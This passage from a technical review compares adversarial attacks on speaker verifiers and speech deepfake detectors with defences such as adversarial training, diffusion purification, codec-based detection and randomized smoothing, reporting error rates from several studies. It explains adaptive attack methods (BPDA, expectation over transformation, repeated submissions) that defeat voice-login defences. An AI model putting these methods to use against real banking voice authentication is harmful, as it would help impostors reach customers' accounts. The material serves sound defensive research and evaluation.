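gradient ≈ (1/R) · Σⱼ ∇ₓL(f(gⱼ(x + δ)), y)

Here gⱼ is the transformation with its j-th random draw, and f is the model. Suppose the true slope for one audio sample is +1 and each draw adds a random error with a standard deviation of 4. A single draw gives the correct sign only about 60% of the time. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.4, which makes the sign correct more than 99% of the time.

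Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with transformations that have no useful gradient, such as quantisation. If a defence rounds 16-bit samples to the nearest multiple of 512, a sample of 740 becomes 512. The budget of 0.002 allows a change of about 65 units, which is enough to raise the sample to 805, and 805 rounds to 1,024. But the gradient at 740 is zero, because a tiny change doesn't alter the rounded value. With BPDA, the attacker uses the real rounding to compute the loss, then calculates the gradients as if the rounding had left the recording unchanged.

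This approximation works only if the transformation's output stays close to its input. Chen and colleagues found that attacks using it defeated quantisation and variable-bit-rate compression, but not constant-bit-rate compression, whose output does not line up with the original samples. They see this as a weakness of the attack that a better approximation might fix. Another of their tests supports that view. On an older model with ten enrolled speakers, constant-bit-rate AAC compression kept accuracy at 76.4% under FakeBob when the attacker ignored the codec, but accuracy fell to 23.1% when FakeBob queried the model with the codec in place.

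These techniques don't guarantee a sound test. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen published defences they examined, although almost all had withstood adaptive attacks by their own developers. They usually used simpler attacks than the developers had, but had to adjust them for each defence. Voice researchers have also begun to test this way. In 2026, Kayhan and Yan attacked their own purification system with a combination of BPDA and EOT, and the share of altered recordings it flagged fell from over 90% to about a third.

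### Feature compression under a stronger attack

Chen and colleagues' best defence combines PGD training with a random transformation they call feature compression. The transformation uses k-means clustering to group similar columns in a recording's grid of frequency measurements, then replaces each group with its average. With one group for every five columns, the roughly 200 columns of a two-second recording become 40. The clustering starts from randomly chosen columns, so the groups differ each time and the attacker cannot know which ones the system will use.

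In the main comparison, the combined defence was right on 85.50% of recordings under PGD-100, compared with 53.83% for PGD training alone. The attack was already adaptive, with R = 50 draws per step. Chen and colleagues then varied its settings on the sample of 1,000 recordings:

| | PGD training | PGD training and feature compression |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before tuning, all recordings | 53.83% | 85.50% |
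| Accuracy after tuning, 1,000 recordings | 47.0% | 60.62% |
| Steps | 100 | 100 |
| Step size after tuning | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| Draws per step after tuning | 1 | 275 |
| Queries per recording after tuning | 100 | 27,500 |

Tuning reduced the advantage of feature compression from almost 32 points to 13.6. The attack kept improving until it used about 275 draws, whereas 50 were enough against a defence that adds random noise. *Stochastic Security*, a 2020 study of a randomised defence for images, found that 20 to 30 were enough. Because a number of draws that is enough for one defence may be far too small for another, a tester has to increase R until accuracy stops falling.

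The increase from 100 to 27,500 queries is a limited obstacle in a white-box attack, because the attacker runs them on their own copy of the model, where a bank's limit on failed logins does not apply. At ten milliseconds each, they would take under five minutes. Randomness can also help an attacker who has several attempts. If an altered recording fools the system on 30% of independent draws, submitting it three times gives about a 66% chance of at least one success.

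Some of the remaining benefit is probably real. Accuracy on unaltered speech also rose, from 95.67% to 97.81%, which fits Chen and colleagues' explanation that random grouping gives the network more varied training data. But 60.62% is only the result of the strongest attack they tried, and the defence's 96.0% accuracy under the ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack was measured with the attack on a mild setting. When they required the attack to fool the model by a wide margin, it succeeded almost every time, though the speech was then only 15.6 dB louder than the added noise.

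### Why adding a transformation can lower robustness

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2023) write in *The defender's perspective on automatic speaker verification* that adversarial training can usually work together with methods that clean or detect altered audio. Chen and colleagues trained a separate model with each transformation in place and attacked it adaptively, with mixed results.

| Added to PGD training | No attack | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-100 |
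|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.67% | 75.20% | 58.19% | 53.83% |
| Average of neighbouring samples | 93.59% | 82.72% | 53.83% | 43.12% |
| Median of neighbouring samples | 92.76% | 65.85% | 49.77% | 44.13% |
| Downsampling | 95.32% | 70.14% | 51.44% | 44.06% |
| Random noise | 95.57% | 71.10% | 61.10% | 59.22% |
| Quantisation | 95.74% | 88.19% | 72.12% | 64.08% |
| Feature compression | 97.81% | 95.06% | 93.65% | 85.50% |

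Three of the six made the model about ten points worse under PGD-100. Averaging is the most misleading because it looks like an improvement under FGSM.

Tramèr and colleagues saw the same effect in several image defences and attribute it to the attack used during training. If a transformation makes it harder for that attack to find harmful alterations, the network trains on examples that are too easy, and a stronger attack later finds the alterations that the first one missed. The results for averaging fit this explanation. The model with averaging lost almost 11 points when the attack went from 10 to 100 steps, compared with about four for PGD training alone, so the ten-step attack was further from the worst case for the model with averaging.

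A transformation can also degrade the speech more than it weakens the attack. Averaging smooths out rapid changes in the waveform, including some that help identify the speaker. An attacker who knows about the averaging can use slow alterations, which pass through almost unchanged.

A transformation that is itself a neural network adds a third problem, because the attacker can target it too. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021), a study of images, found that attacks caused the cleaning network to produce images with more unwanted noise than the altered ones it had received. This amplification cannot explain the results for averaging and medians, because neither the average nor the median of several samples can change by more than ε if no single sample does.

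The better results for quantisation and random noise are also less certain than they look. The attack on quantisation relied on the BPDA approximation. Under FakeBob, which doesn't need that approximation, the model with quantisation had an accuracy of 79.84%, compared with 85.63% for the model with PGD training alone.

### Filters against an adversarially trained detector

All of these results concern speaker classifiers. For spoofing detectors, Alavi (2026), in *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters*, tested detectors trained on additive noise against Malafide filters. The attack was adaptive, with a new filter computed against each trained detector. The detectors combined AASIST with a large pre-trained speech model and were trained on the 2019 logical access data. Alavi tested them on that dataset and on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake speech found online.

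One version used FGSM-style training, with one-step noise 30 dB below the speech. Another trained on eight filters that were updated along with the detector. After every batch, each filter took one step towards increasing the detector's error, using gradients already computed in training. Four filters learned to make spoofs look genuine and four to make genuine speech look fake, but all eight processed both kinds of recording, so the detector could not infer the label from the filter.

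| Training | 2019 data, filter attack | In-the-Wild, no attack | In-the-Wild, filter attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.0% | 11.0% | 37.2% |
| Random filters | 8.7% | 13.2% | 36.7% |
| One-step additive noise | 6.4% | 11.5% | 44.9% |
| Worst-case filters | 5.1% | 13.1% | 27.8% |

The figures are EERs averaged over five training runs. Training on additive noise more than halved the EER under attack on the familiar 2019 dataset, but raised it by almost eight points on In-the-Wild. With the 2019 data alone, robustness to noise would have appeared to carry over to filters. The comparison is not a fair test of adversarial training in general, because Alavi used a single untuned noise setting and one-step training, which had also failed on speaker classifiers.

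The strongest evidence for worst-case filters comes from comparing them with random ones. Alavi fixed the hypothesis and the test in advance, and over ten runs the EER on In-the-Wild under attack was 28.7% with worst-case filters and 36.7% with random ones. An earlier preregistered comparison, with different settings and tests, had found no benefit. Worst-case filters did better than standard training in four of five runs, but five runs are too few to be sure of that advantage.

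In a further experiment on ASVspoof 5 development data, changing how the model was selected worked about as well as training with worst-case filters, and was much simpler. Engineers usually save a model after each epoch and keep the one that does best on a validation set. When Alavi validated on synthesisers absent from training, the standard detector's EER under attack fell from 47.4% to 18.3%, compared with 19.5% for a detector trained with worst-case filters and selected the same way. The selected models came from much earlier epochs, so part of the weakness may have come from overfitting to familiar synthesisers. The experiment used three runs, and Alavi selected and tested the models on data from the same corpus.

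### What a convincing evaluation reports

An accuracy or EER under attack means little without the settings that produced it. A convincing evaluation needs to report at least:

- the budget, preferably with results for several, including one so large that any working attack should succeed almost every time;
- the norm, with at least one attack that uses a different norm from training and one that needs no gradients;
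- the number and size of the steps, with evidence that more or smaller steps do not make the result worse;
- the number of random starts, counting a recording as correct only if the model withstands all of them;
- an adaptive attack on the whole defence, with the number of draws for any random part and the approximation used for any part without gradients;
- the score of the same model on the same recordings without an attack.

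Testing with alterations crafted against an undefended model also helps. If these work better than a direct attack, the direct attack is probably following misleading gradients. Alavi ran this check on twelve filter-trained configurations, and the direct attack was stronger every time. However, the direct attack had not reached its full strength, because on two training runs, tripling the number of attack steps to 4,500 raised the EER with worst-case filters from 32.3% to 36.1%.

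Chen and colleagues' figure of 47.0% for PGD training meets most of these requirements. The attack used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.002 and 100 steps of 0.00005 on 1,000 recordings. The 100 queries imply a single start for each recording, so more starts might lower the 47.0% further. The clean score of 95.67% comes from all 2,887 recordings instead of the same 1,000.

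## What worst-case robustness costs in equal error rate

Adversarial training usually lowers a model's error under attack and raises its error on ordinary calls. Weighing these effects requires both the model's clean EER, which is its equal error rate on unaltered recordings, and its worst-case error, which is its error rate when someone attacks every trial within a given budget. Kayhan and Yan measure both on matched lists. Their clean list has 600 genuine recordings and 600 spoofs, and their attacked list keeps the genuine recordings but replaces each spoof with an altered version. This suits a voice login, where only the impostor alters audio.

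### A fixed threshold and a recomputed EER

Studies report error under attack in two ways. Some count how many altered impostor trials reach a preset threshold. Others recompute the EER on the attacked trials, which moves the threshold to the point where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal.

The earlier invented example, with ten genuine and ten false claims, shows how much the results can differ. Without an attack, the EER is 20%, at a threshold of 0.50. The table adds three attacks on the false claims.

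| Attack on the false claims | Accepted at 0.50 | Recomputed EER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Raises every score by 0.20 | 5 of 10 | 30% |
| Raises scores below 0.50 to 0.51, then stops | 10 of 10 | 20% |
| Raises every score to 0.75 | 10 of 10 | 80% |

The attack that stops at 0.51 gets every false claim accepted at the bank's threshold of 0.50, but the EER does not change. An evaluator who recomputes the EER moves the threshold to 0.52, which rejects the eight altered claims and no additional customers. The bank set its threshold before the attack, and if it did move to 0.52, the attacker could aim for 0.53. Raising every false claim's score to 0.75 does the bank the same harm at 0.50, but the recomputed EER is four times as high.

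In Kayhan and Yan's tests, the Carlini-Wagner attack on the detector RawGAT-ST succeeded 97.9% of the time, but the recomputed EER was only 20.70%. On AASIST, where their three attacks succeeded between 94% and 95% of the time, the EER reached 61.92%. The RawGAT-ST EER is probably low because Carlini-Wagner looks for the smallest alteration that works, so many altered spoofs score just past the threshold and below most genuine speech.

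Recomputed EERs also depend on how many steps the attack runs. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* reports that an unprotected ECAPA-TDNN verifier with a clean EER of 1.25% reached 12.90% after 5 steps of FGSM with momentum, 46.40% after 20 and 81.20% after 200. After 5 steps, the verifier's minDCF was already 0.996, about as bad as giving every caller the same answer, so the 12.90% EER greatly understates the damage.

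For a bank, the false acceptance rate at a threshold chosen on clean recordings is more useful than the equal error rate. Retraining changes the scale of the scores, so engineers have to choose that threshold again before attacking the retrained model.

### A verifier's clean EER before and after

Li and colleagues provide the most direct measurement for a verifier, using a ResNet34 speaker encoder that they fine-tuned for speech synthesis. They measured the encoder's clean EER on VoxCeleb1-O, a standard verification test. They also fine-tuned one copy on PGD examples and another on examples from a weaker attack that uses the Adam optimiser. Each success rate in the table comes from 2,560 altered recordings, and the last two columns give average cosine similarities under PGD.

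| Fine-tuning | Clean EER | Adam attack succeeds | PGD succeeds | Similarity to target | Similarity to own speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.957% | 99.53% | 100% | 0.959 | 0.074 |
| Adam examples | 2.350% | 9.65% | 37.85% | 0.546 | 0.618 |
| PGD examples | 4.626% | 1.56% | 4.02% | 0.392 | 0.781 |

PGD training stopped almost all the attacks but multiplied the clean EER by 4.8. At the EER threshold, a bank that receives 100,000 genuine calls would reject about 4,600 of them instead of 960. Training on the weaker attack raised the clean EER by less than half as much, but more than a third of PGD attacks still succeeded.

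The success rates differ from false acceptance rates because Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if the altered recording's embedding is closest to the target speaker's, and as blocked if it is still closest to the original speaker's. A bank compares the recording only with the claimed customer's voice, as Wang and colleagues did in their loudspeaker tests. If an altered recording has a similarity of 0.78 to the impostor's own voice and 0.45 to the customer's, Li and colleagues would count it as blocked, but a verifier with a threshold of 0.40 would accept it. After PGD training, the average similarity to the target was still 0.392, so the actual false acceptance rate could be well above 4%.

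The large perturbation budget probably made the clean EER worse than it had to be. It was 5% of each recording's peak amplitude. For a recording that peaks at 0.5, that is 0.025, more than twelve times the 0.002 used in the LibriSpeech experiments. Li and colleagues chose a large budget to generate adversarial examples faster, and they point out that a smaller one with more steps would make the alterations less noticeable.

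They also fine-tuned without data augmentation, although the encoder's original training had included noise, reverberation and speed changes. Dropping these for three epochs might have raised the clean EER even with no adversarial examples. A copy fine-tuned for three epochs on clean recordings would have separated the two effects, but the comparison does not include one.

### How common attacks must be for training to pay off

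Whether a clean EER of 4.626% is worth accepting depends on how many calls are attacks. Suppose the verifier runs at its clean EER threshold, every error costs the same, and a share a of all trials are PGD attacks. If E is the clean EER and S the attack's success rate, the overall error rate is

(1 − a) · E + a · S

Two models have the same overall error when

a / (1 − a) = (rise in clean EER) / (fall in attack success)

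For PGD training against no defence, the right-hand side is (4.626 − 0.957) / (100 − 4.02), or 0.038, so *a* is about 3.7%. PGD training is therefore better than no defence once more than roughly one trial in 27 is an attack.

| Share of trials that are attacks | No defence | Adam training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| 3.7% | 4.6% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
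| 10% | 10.9% | 5.9% | 4.6% |

At 3.7%, however, training on the weaker attack is better than either no defence or PGD training. It becomes better than no defence at about 2.2% and stays better than PGD training up to about 6.3%.

The calculation is only an illustration, because S measures which embedding is nearest, not whether a trial is accepted at a threshold. PGD's 4% success rate after training may also be too low an estimate for customers whose voices were not in the training data, but even a 40% rate would raise the break-even share only to about 5.8%.

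The assumption of equal costs matters more. If almost all ordinary trials come from genuine customers, and accepting an attack costs ten times as much as refusing a customer, the break-even share falls to about 0.4%. In practice the bank would also move its threshold, following the rule that Kurnaz and colleagues set out.

The share of claims that are attacks is the hardest number to estimate. ASVspoof 5 assumed that 5% of claims are spoofs, but that figure was chosen for scoring entries and covers spoofs of every kind. The share would also depend on the defence, since criminals have more reason to use an attack that always works.

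### Clean error in other studies

The next table compares this result with others. It gives the EER for verifiers and for the detectors of Kawa and Alavi. The other rows give the share of unaltered recordings that the model misclassified.

| Study and model | Added to training | Clean error before | Clean error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, verifier | PGD, 5% of peak | 0.96% | 4.63% |
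| Pal and colleagues, speaker classifier | PGD, 0.002 | 0.45% | 2.70% |
| Chen and colleagues, speaker classifier | PGD, 0.002 | 0.94% | 4.33% |
| Jati and colleagues, speaker classifier | PGD, 0.002 | 6% | 8% |
| Joshi and colleagues, speaker classifier | PGD, 0.001 | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Joshi and colleagues, speaker classifier | PGD, 0.01 | 0.0% | 29.1% |
| Kawa and colleagues, detector | FGSM, PGD and FAB | 2.3% | 8.8% |
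| Alavi, detector | Worst-case filters | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Wu and colleagues, SENet detector | PGD on spectrograms | 0.03% | 0.25% |
| Jati and colleagues, speaker classifier | Lipschitz penalty | 6% | 4% |
| *Adversarial regularization*, verifier | FGSM | 4.87% | about 3.95% |

Clean error rose in nine of the eleven rows, and in six of those it reached three to eight times its original value. For a model that was wrong on fewer than one recording in a hundred, an increase of two or three percentage points means several times as many mistakes.

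Clean error fell only in the last two rows. Both models had a fairly high error rate to begin with, and Jati and colleagues suggest that the Lipschitz penalty helped because it reduced overfitting. Neither improvement came with strong protection. (The detector that Wang and Hansen trained is not a clear third case, because its low clean EER reflects several other changes as well.)

### Four explanations for the loss

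Li and colleagues blame a shift in the training data, because altered recordings are "cross-domain data" that differ from the encoder's test data. If so, random alterations should do similar damage. Alavi trained one detector on random filters with the same length and energy as the worst-case ones, which allows that comparison. The table gives clean EERs on the 2019 logical access test, on speech sent over telephone and internet calls in ASVspoof 2021, and on recordings compressed with three codecs absent from training.

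| Training | 2019 test | 2021 calls | Unseen codecs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Random filters | 1.6% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| Worst-case filters | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Worst-case filters, largest budget | 2.6% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| One-step additive noise | 1.4% | 2.2% | 1.6% |

On the first two tests, random filters raised EER as much as worst-case filters did, which supports the explanation. But those results are averages over five training runs, and in five further runs, clean EER on the 2019 test was 0.94 points higher with worst-case filters than with random ones. Some of the increase therefore seems to come from the filters being adversarial.

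For speaker classifiers, the evidence against a simple data shift as the cause is stronger. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned a network on Gaussian noise far louder than their PGD examples. It still recognised 99.4% of clean recordings, and 98.0% when they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 during the test. But PGD training with a budget of only 0.01 reduced clean accuracy to 70.9%.

There is clearer evidence that the size of the budget affects clean accuracy. In the same study, PGD training with a budget of 0.0001 left clean accuracy at 98.8%. Raising the budget to 0.001 lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points, and raising it to 0.01 lowered it by a further 26.3. Under attacks of size 0.001, the model trained with 0.01 was also right much less often than the model trained with 0.001, because it made so many mistakes even without an attack.

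Alavi's filters fit this pattern only roughly. The clean EER was 1.5% at the smallest filter budget, 1.4% at the middle one and 2.6% at the largest, and it varied by up to about a point between training runs. The strength of the attack at a given budget doesn't reliably predict the loss in clean performance either. Li and colleagues found that training with the stronger attack reduced clean performance more, but in Jati and colleagues' tests, training with FGSM, the weaker attack, lowered clean accuracy by 12 points, while training with PGD lowered it by only two.

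The limited-capacity explanation is that a small network cannot learn to handle both ordinary and altered recordings. The detector of Kawa and colleagues has 467,425 parameters and lost 6.5 points, while Alavi's is built on a pre-trained model with about 300 million and lost one. But these studies used different attacks and data, and the speaker classifier that Jati and colleagues trained is smaller than both detectors but lost two points. Pal and colleagues later reduced clean error to 2.7% after PGD training with the same type of network, so its capacity does not explain the 8% in the earlier study. None of these studies tested the explanation properly by training small and large versions of one network with the same recipe.

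The last explanation is that a robust model cannot rely on faint cues that an attacker could erase, even though they help on ordinary recordings. Detectors do depend on such cues. When Kayhan and Yan added noise to every recording as a defence, without retraining, AASIST's clean EER rose to between 9.83% and 14.42%, depending on the method. Alavi's results also fit this explanation. A filter changes the balance of frequencies, so a detector trained against filters has to rely less on that balance. Its clean EER on In-the-Wild rose by 2.1 points, compared with only 0.5 points after training on additive noise.

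The main counterevidence comes from Wu and colleagues' detectors, which lost at most 0.22 points of clean accuracy despite a large perturbation budget. Their test used the same synthesisers as training, though, so the detectors probably still had plenty of strong cues after they stopped using the faint ones. This explanation is plausible but largely untested, because no experiment has yet identified which cues a speech detector loses in adversarial training.

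### Lower clean and attacked error together

A higher clean EER can be attributed to robust training only if the ordinary model was well trained. Alavi's model-selection experiment, from November 2026, suggests that part of the apparent increase comes from a weak baseline. Validating on unfamiliar synthesisers made the standard detector about as robust as training with worst-case filters did, and the clean EERs show how each option affects performance without an attack. Each cell gives the clean EER, then the recomputed EER under a Malafide attack, on a further set of unfamiliar synthesisers.

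| Training | Usual selection | Selection on unfamiliar synthesisers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.5% / 47.4% | 5.1% / 18.3% |
| Random filters | 13.3% / 33.7% | 9.3% / 25.2% |
| Worst-case filters, middle budget | 13.0% / 31.7% | 10.5% / 19.5% |
| One-step additive noise | 14.8% / 33.7% | 7.4% / 22.5% |

With the usual selection, every defence lowers the attacked EER and raises the clean one, which suggests a trade-off. With the better selection, the standard detector has the lowest clean and attacked EERs, and worst-case filters double the clean EER without improving robustness.

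However, the standard detector's better result came from a longer training run than the others. The better selection rule also slightly increased errors on familiar synthesisers, raising the clean EER by 0.5 points and the attacked EER by 0.9 over all 48 runs.

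## Purification, detection and certified bounds compared with adversarial training

A bank can defend its speaker verifier without retraining it, either by changing every incoming recording to destroy possible adversarial alterations (purification) or by looking for signs of such alterations and refusing the call (detection). In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) argue for both because, they say, adversarial training requires the defender to know the attack, which is impossible. That overstates the case, since PGD training also protected speaker classifiers against two other attacks, FakeBob and SirenAttack, though not against Kenansville.

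### Adding noise and removing it again

Many recent purifiers use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from audio step by step. The purifier first adds noise to the recording:

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · n

Here n is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and aₜ falls from almost 1 towards 0 as the number of steps t grows. The network then estimates the noise and subtracts it, which ideally also removes the attacker's alteration. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) reports that a remover can reduce an alteration's effect without any information about the attack.

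*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, from July 2026, tests whether diffusion purification works mainly by adding noise or by removing it. The verifier was an ECAPA-TDNN with a clean EER of 1.25%, and 50 steps of FGSM with momentum raised its EER to 69.35%. AudioPure, a diffusion purifier from 2023, lowered the attacked EER to 3.85% with one step of adding and removing noise. Adding the noise without removing it gave 4.05% in about a tenth of the time. With three steps, removing the noise raised the attacked EER from 5.95% to 7.00%.

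In the noise schedule for the study's own method, one step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. This is a clearly audible hiss, about 16 dB below speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.06. The attacker could change each sample by at most 30 units, or about 0.0009 if these are 16-bit audio units, so the noise is roughly eleven times the attack's limit. The noise has little effect on the verifier because random changes mostly cancel. The attacker's changes add up only while the network's gradients stay close to those the attacker computed, and the noise probably shifts those gradients.

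### Noise that a network chooses

The Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor, or PnP, replaces purely random noise with a mixture. A network computes a pattern from the recording, and PnP adds 0.7 times that pattern to about 0.71 times random noise. To train the network, the researchers kept the verifier fixed and minimised

max(0, 0.9 − s(x, x̂)) + max(0, 0.9 − s(x, x̂′))

plus a small penalty on the energy of the noise. Here s is the verifier's score, x is a clean recording, and x̂ and x̂′ are the purified versions of x and of its altered copy. The first term preserves genuine speech, and the second pulls altered speech back towards the original voice. PnP therefore also learns from adversarial examples but, unlike in adversarial training, they come from a fixed set crafted against the unprotected verifier.

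The table gives EERs for the ECAPA-TDNN under the 50-step attack. In the fourth column, the attacker also computes gradients through the purifier. The last column gives the processing time, including the verifier's, as a share of the recording's length.

| Purifier | Clean | Attack ignores purifier | Attack includes purifier | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – | – |
| Random noise, 0.01 | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% | 0.006 |
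| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% | 0.050 |
| PnP, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% | 0.014 |
| PnP, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% | 0.014 |
| PnP, noise added at full strength | 4.30% | 6.70% | 53.30% | 0.014 |

PnP's main advantage over random noise is on clean speech, since random noise did slightly better against the attack that ignored the purifier. Purification takes 0.014 times the recording's length on the GPU used in the test, or 28 milliseconds for a two-second recording, while adversarial training adds no time to a call.

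The adaptive results weaken the finding that noise provides most of the protection. AudioPure and plain noise worked almost equally well against an attacker who ignored them, but against one who took them into account, the EER was 41.60% with plain noise and 10.40% with AudioPure. AudioPure's noise removal may provide real protection, or it may only make the gradients harder to follow. The study does not distinguish between these explanations. Its description of the attack also does not mention averaging over draws of the noise (expectation over transformation), so a stronger attack might raise these figures.

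PnP raised the EER on clean speech by a factor of 1.4, compared with 4.8 for the speaker encoder that Li and colleagues trained on PGD examples in 2024. The two systems' results under attack are not comparable because Li and colleagues allowed much larger alterations.

PnP also worked on three verifiers that were not used to train it, with EERs under attack between 0.70% and 2.90%. A bank that replaces its verifier could therefore keep the purifier. However, these attacks were not designed to defeat PnP, so the EERs of these verifiers under adaptive attacks are unknown.

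### Detectors trained on known attacks

In *Investigating Robustness of Adversarial Samples Detection for Automatic Speaker Verification*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) made what they describe as the first attempt to protect a verifier with a separate detector of adversarial examples. They trained a small convolutional network on equal numbers of altered and unaltered recordings. The study used two attacks, BIM, which is PGD without a random start, and JSMA, which changes one feature value at a time.

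The detector was more than 99% accurate on the kinds of attack it had trained on. Its EER rose by at most 6.27 percentage points when the altered audio came from an attack on an unfamiliar verifier. But a detector trained on BIM had an EER of 50.55% on JSMA, which is no better than guessing and 50.37 points worse than on BIM. A detector trained on JSMA had an EER of 10.15% on BIM, and training on both attacks brought the EER below 1% on each. Detection depends on familiar attacks at least as strongly as adversarial training does.

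A detector trained on BIM attacks with a perturbation budget of 1 classified only 48.65% of recordings correctly when the budget was 0.3, but one trained at 0.3 also recognised larger alterations. Adversarially trained verifiers tend to have the opposite problem and do worse on alterations larger than those they were trained on, because larger alterations are easier to detect but harder to withstand.

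### Comparing scores before and after a codec

Newer detectors avoid training on attacks. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*, pass each recording through a neural codec, which compresses speech into a short list of codes and rebuilds it. The verifier scores the recording before and after, and the detector flags it if

|s − s′| > τ

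where s and s′ are the two scores. The codec should change little that matters in genuine speech but destroy much of an adversarial alteration, so a large difference is suspicious. Engineers choose τ from genuine recordings alone by deciding how many false alarms they will accept.

At a false alarm rate of 1% on genuine recordings, the best of 15 codec versions flagged 90.97% of BIM examples at a budget of 5, 97.90% at 10 and 99.32% at 15. Another codec, EnCodec, flagged only 31.83% at a budget of 10. The best version was much less useful for purification than for detection. At a budget of 10, it lowered the attacked EER from 90.57% to 29.31% and raised the clean EER from 2.88% to 3.32%.

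PnP can also serve as a detector in the same way. At the same false alarm rate, its score shift flagged 96.60% of 50-step PGD examples, and the shift from random noise flagged 94.55%. False alarms on 1% of genuine calls do less harm than the rise of about 3.7 points in clean EER from PGD training of the encoder in 2024. The codec detector also adds some delay, because the system has to run the codec on every recording and score it twice.

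That comparison favors detection because none of these detection tests involved an attacker who knew about the detector. Such an attacker would look for a recording that scores well both before and after processing. The adaptive examples crafted against one-step PnP produced an EER of 11.15% with PnP and 14.60% without it. This suggests that some of them already score well both ways, although the attack was not designed for that.

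### How randomized smoothing gives a guarantee

Success against tested attacks leaves open whether an untested one would work. Randomized smoothing can rule out every sufficiently small alteration. The system makes many copies of a recording, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and gives the answer that the model chooses most often. If p is the share of noisy copies that receive this answer, and p is above one half, no alteration with a length (ℓ2 norm) below

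R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. An alteration moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the majority answer cannot change.

If σ = 0.01 and 99% of the copies agree, R is 0.01 × 2.33, or about 0.023. With the budget of 0.002 from the LibriSpeech experiments, an alteration of a two-second recording can have a Euclidean norm more than 15 times R. Covering it with the same agreement would require a σ of about 0.15. That noise is 8 dB louder than speech at a level of 0.06.

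The system also has to estimate p. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, use 10,000 noisy copies of each recording and allow a 0.1% chance of error. Even if the model gives every copy the same label, they can conclude only that p is at least about 0.9993, which limits R to 3.2σ. Running the model 10,000 times may be acceptable in an evaluation, but it is a lot of computation for every call.

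### Smoothing against an adversarial training baseline

Joshi and colleagues compared adversarial training with smoothing and other ways of processing the audio, using a classifier of 40 speakers. For smoothing, they fine-tuned the classifier on noisy speech and then gave it a single noisy copy of each recording, so the defence had no certificate.

Two of the other defences rebuild the audio. A variational autoencoder compresses the spectrogram and reconstructs it, and a vocoder generates a new waveform from the mel spectrogram. In the table, "approximate" means the attacker used BPDA instead of the defence's true gradients, and "exact" means the attacker had those gradients. The figures are the shares of recordings the classifier identified correctly.

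| Defence | Clean | BIM, ε = 0.001 | BIM, ε = 0.01 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| PGD training, random ε up to 0.01 | 75.5% | 72.7% | 39.4% | 30.3% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.2 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Autoencoder, exact | 99.4% | 35.3% | 1.3% | 50.2% |
| Vocoder, approximate | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| Vocoder, exact | 97.0% | 36.4% | 0.8% | 37.5% |
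| Smoothing, then vocoder, exact | 95.8% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 92.8% |

With the vocoder, accuracy at ε = 0.01 was 99.5% when the attacker lacked the vocoder's gradients but only 0.8% when the attacker had them, far below the 39.4% for PGD training. Smoothing did much better than PGD training in every column, although PGD training with a smaller budget had also reached 90.3% at ε = 0.001.

Longer attacks reduce the advantage of smoothing. In the main comparison, smoothing combined with the vocoder was about 95% accurate at ε = 0.001 and 97% at ε = 0.01 against attacks that used approximate gradients. Accuracy fell to between 70% and 78% under attacks with 50 or 100 steps. Each extra step gives the attacker another sample of the noise, so a longer attack partly averages the noise out. Joshi and colleagues do not report equally long attacks on the adversarially trained models.

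The results were also much worse when they moved from 40 known speakers to verification on VoxCeleb1. The table gives EERs with exact gradients.

| Defence | Clean | BIM, ε = 0.0001 | BIM, ε = 0.001 | BIM, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20% | 48.89% | 50.00% | 50.00% |
| Vocoder | 3.08% | 23.98% | 50.00% | 50.00% |
| Smoothing (σ = 0.1), then vocoder | 21.29% | 22.28% | 27.89% | 49.48% |

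Smoothing limited the damage at ε = 0.001 but raised the clean EER almost tenfold, twice the relative increase from PGD training in 2024. A system can evidently tolerate a lot of noise when choosing among 40 speakers, but less when it has to distinguish the target speaker from everyone else.

### Certified speaker identification

Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, apply smoothing to speaker embeddings. They average the embeddings of many noisy copies into one vector **g** and find the two closest enrolled speakers, **c₁** and **c₂**. The certified radius is

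R = σ · Φ⁻¹(φ), with φ = 1/2 + **g** · (**c₁** − **c₂**) / (2‖**c₁** − **c₂**‖)

The further **g** lies on **c₁**'s side, the larger φ and R become. No alteration smaller than R can change which enrolled speaker is closest.

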